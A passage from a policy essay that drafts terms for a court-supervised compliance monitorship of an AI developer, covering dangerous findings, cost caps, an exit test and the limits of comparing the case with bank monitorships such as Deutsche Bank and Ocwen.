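A monitor's report also does little good if nobody reads it. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office found that the Justice Department had lost twelve reports from seven monitors, according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal. The 30-day deadline would at least show whether the office was keeping up.

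Publishing these figures would have helped outsiders judge the delays at Deutsche Bank. The settlement could borrow its wording on secrecy from New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), the pending bill on yearly outside checks. The bill excludes from the public summary anything that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

**7. Bad findings**

> If the monitor finds an imminent danger, it tells the developer, the attorney general and the office within 24 hours. For any other serious fault, the developer has ten business days to submit a repair plan or contest the finding before the judge. The developer may not release a more capable model until the monitor has retested the repair or the judge has overruled the finding.

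This limit on new releases is based on the limit on Ocwen's purchases. If an existing model is itself dangerous, the attorney general can ask the judge to restrict it.

At Deutsche Bank, DFS itself decided disputes over the monitor's recommendations. A judge is a fairer choice, particularly because a delay of several weeks could cost an AI developer far more than its penalty. The monitor should also need a written finding before it takes up a new subject. At Bristol-Myers Squibb, the chief executive lost his job after the monitor uncovered antitrust violations unrelated to the original case. Prosecutors may welcome such discoveries, but a company that fears them will be less open with its monitor.

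**8. Cost**

> The settlement caps the monitor's hourly rates and limits the total cost to $10 million. The monitor submits a budget for each phase. Only the judge can raise the limit, after hearing from the developer.

Ocwen's uncapped bills show the risk of setting no limit on fees. The method comes from the Justice Department memorandum. As a rough check on the figure, eight people each working 1,800 hours a year for eighteen months at an average of $400 an hour would cost $8.64 million, leaving about $1.4 million for computing and security.

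The total would be about 0.13% of the developer's revenue over the eighteen months and at least two and a half times the fine. Under the memorandum, prosecutors are supposed to keep costs in proportion to the offense, partly as measured by the fine. But the fine is small here because the RAISE Act caps it, so the seriousness of the risk is a better guide to what the review should cost.

**9. Exit test**

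> Within 90 days of starting, the monitor writes an exit test for the judge to approve. The developer passes if it completes every promised assessment before each of two consecutive releases and the monitor can reproduce the results. The attorney general decides whether the developer has passed within 30 days of the second release. The monitorship ends after eighteen months, but she may extend it once, by six months, if she gives written reasons. A year after it ends, the monitor returns for one unannounced test.

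Standard Chartered's business restrictions had no such deadline and lasted more than five years. Under this draft, somebody has to decide, and the developer can go to the judge if nobody does. A developer that releases only one model during the term could take the second half of the test with a model it uses internally. The developer's chief executive should also certify that the repairs are in place, as the Justice Department already requires in its corporate settlements.

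The return visit is included because research has found that violations rise again after a monitor leaves. Gallo and colleagues also found that improvements in companies' attitudes to compliance lasted longer where the monitor stayed longer, which is a reason not to make the term much shorter than eighteen months.

### Where the analogy with banks strains

**The developer writes its own standard.** Unlike a bank's monitor, this monitor would mostly apply the developer's own framework. The settlement should therefore bar the developer from weakening that framework during the monitorship. Otherwise, the developer could drop the promise it broke and easily pass the exit test.

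The developer promised that outside experts would test each model, but it didn't say which results would stop a release. It could release a model after an alarming result and still arguably comply with its framework. The monitor could report the danger but would have no agreed standard for calling the result a failure. The exit test could set a pass mark for this developer, as Ocwen's monitor set benchmarks for Ocwen's purchases.

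The first developer to get a monitor would be one that had made a specific promise, so its competitors might make vaguer promises to protect themselves. A settlement can't fix this, but minimum standards in law could.

**Few people outside the AI laboratories have the skills a monitor would need.** DFS could choose monitors from an established profession of lawyers, accountants and investigators who know banking. Nobody seems to have counted the people who can competently test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, but many of them work for the developers or left them recently, so a strict two-year rule would exclude some of the best candidates. The supply of independent firms will also shrink as six large companies hire the outside auditors they promised the White House, because an auditor that works for one of them could hardly monitor another.

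One solution is for a firm with monitorship experience to lead, under the full conflict rules, and hire technical specialists for particular tests. The specialists could include people who had left another developer within the past two years, provided they disclosed that job and the monitored developer could object to anyone likely to carry its secrets to a competitor. The state's new AI research center at Binghamton University could lend researchers.

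If skilled people are still scarce, the monitor should run fewer tests rather than use people who can't run them well. Coinbase had to redo many of its contractors' reviews. At an AI developer, a badly run test could be worse than none, because the developer could cite the result as proof that its model is safe.
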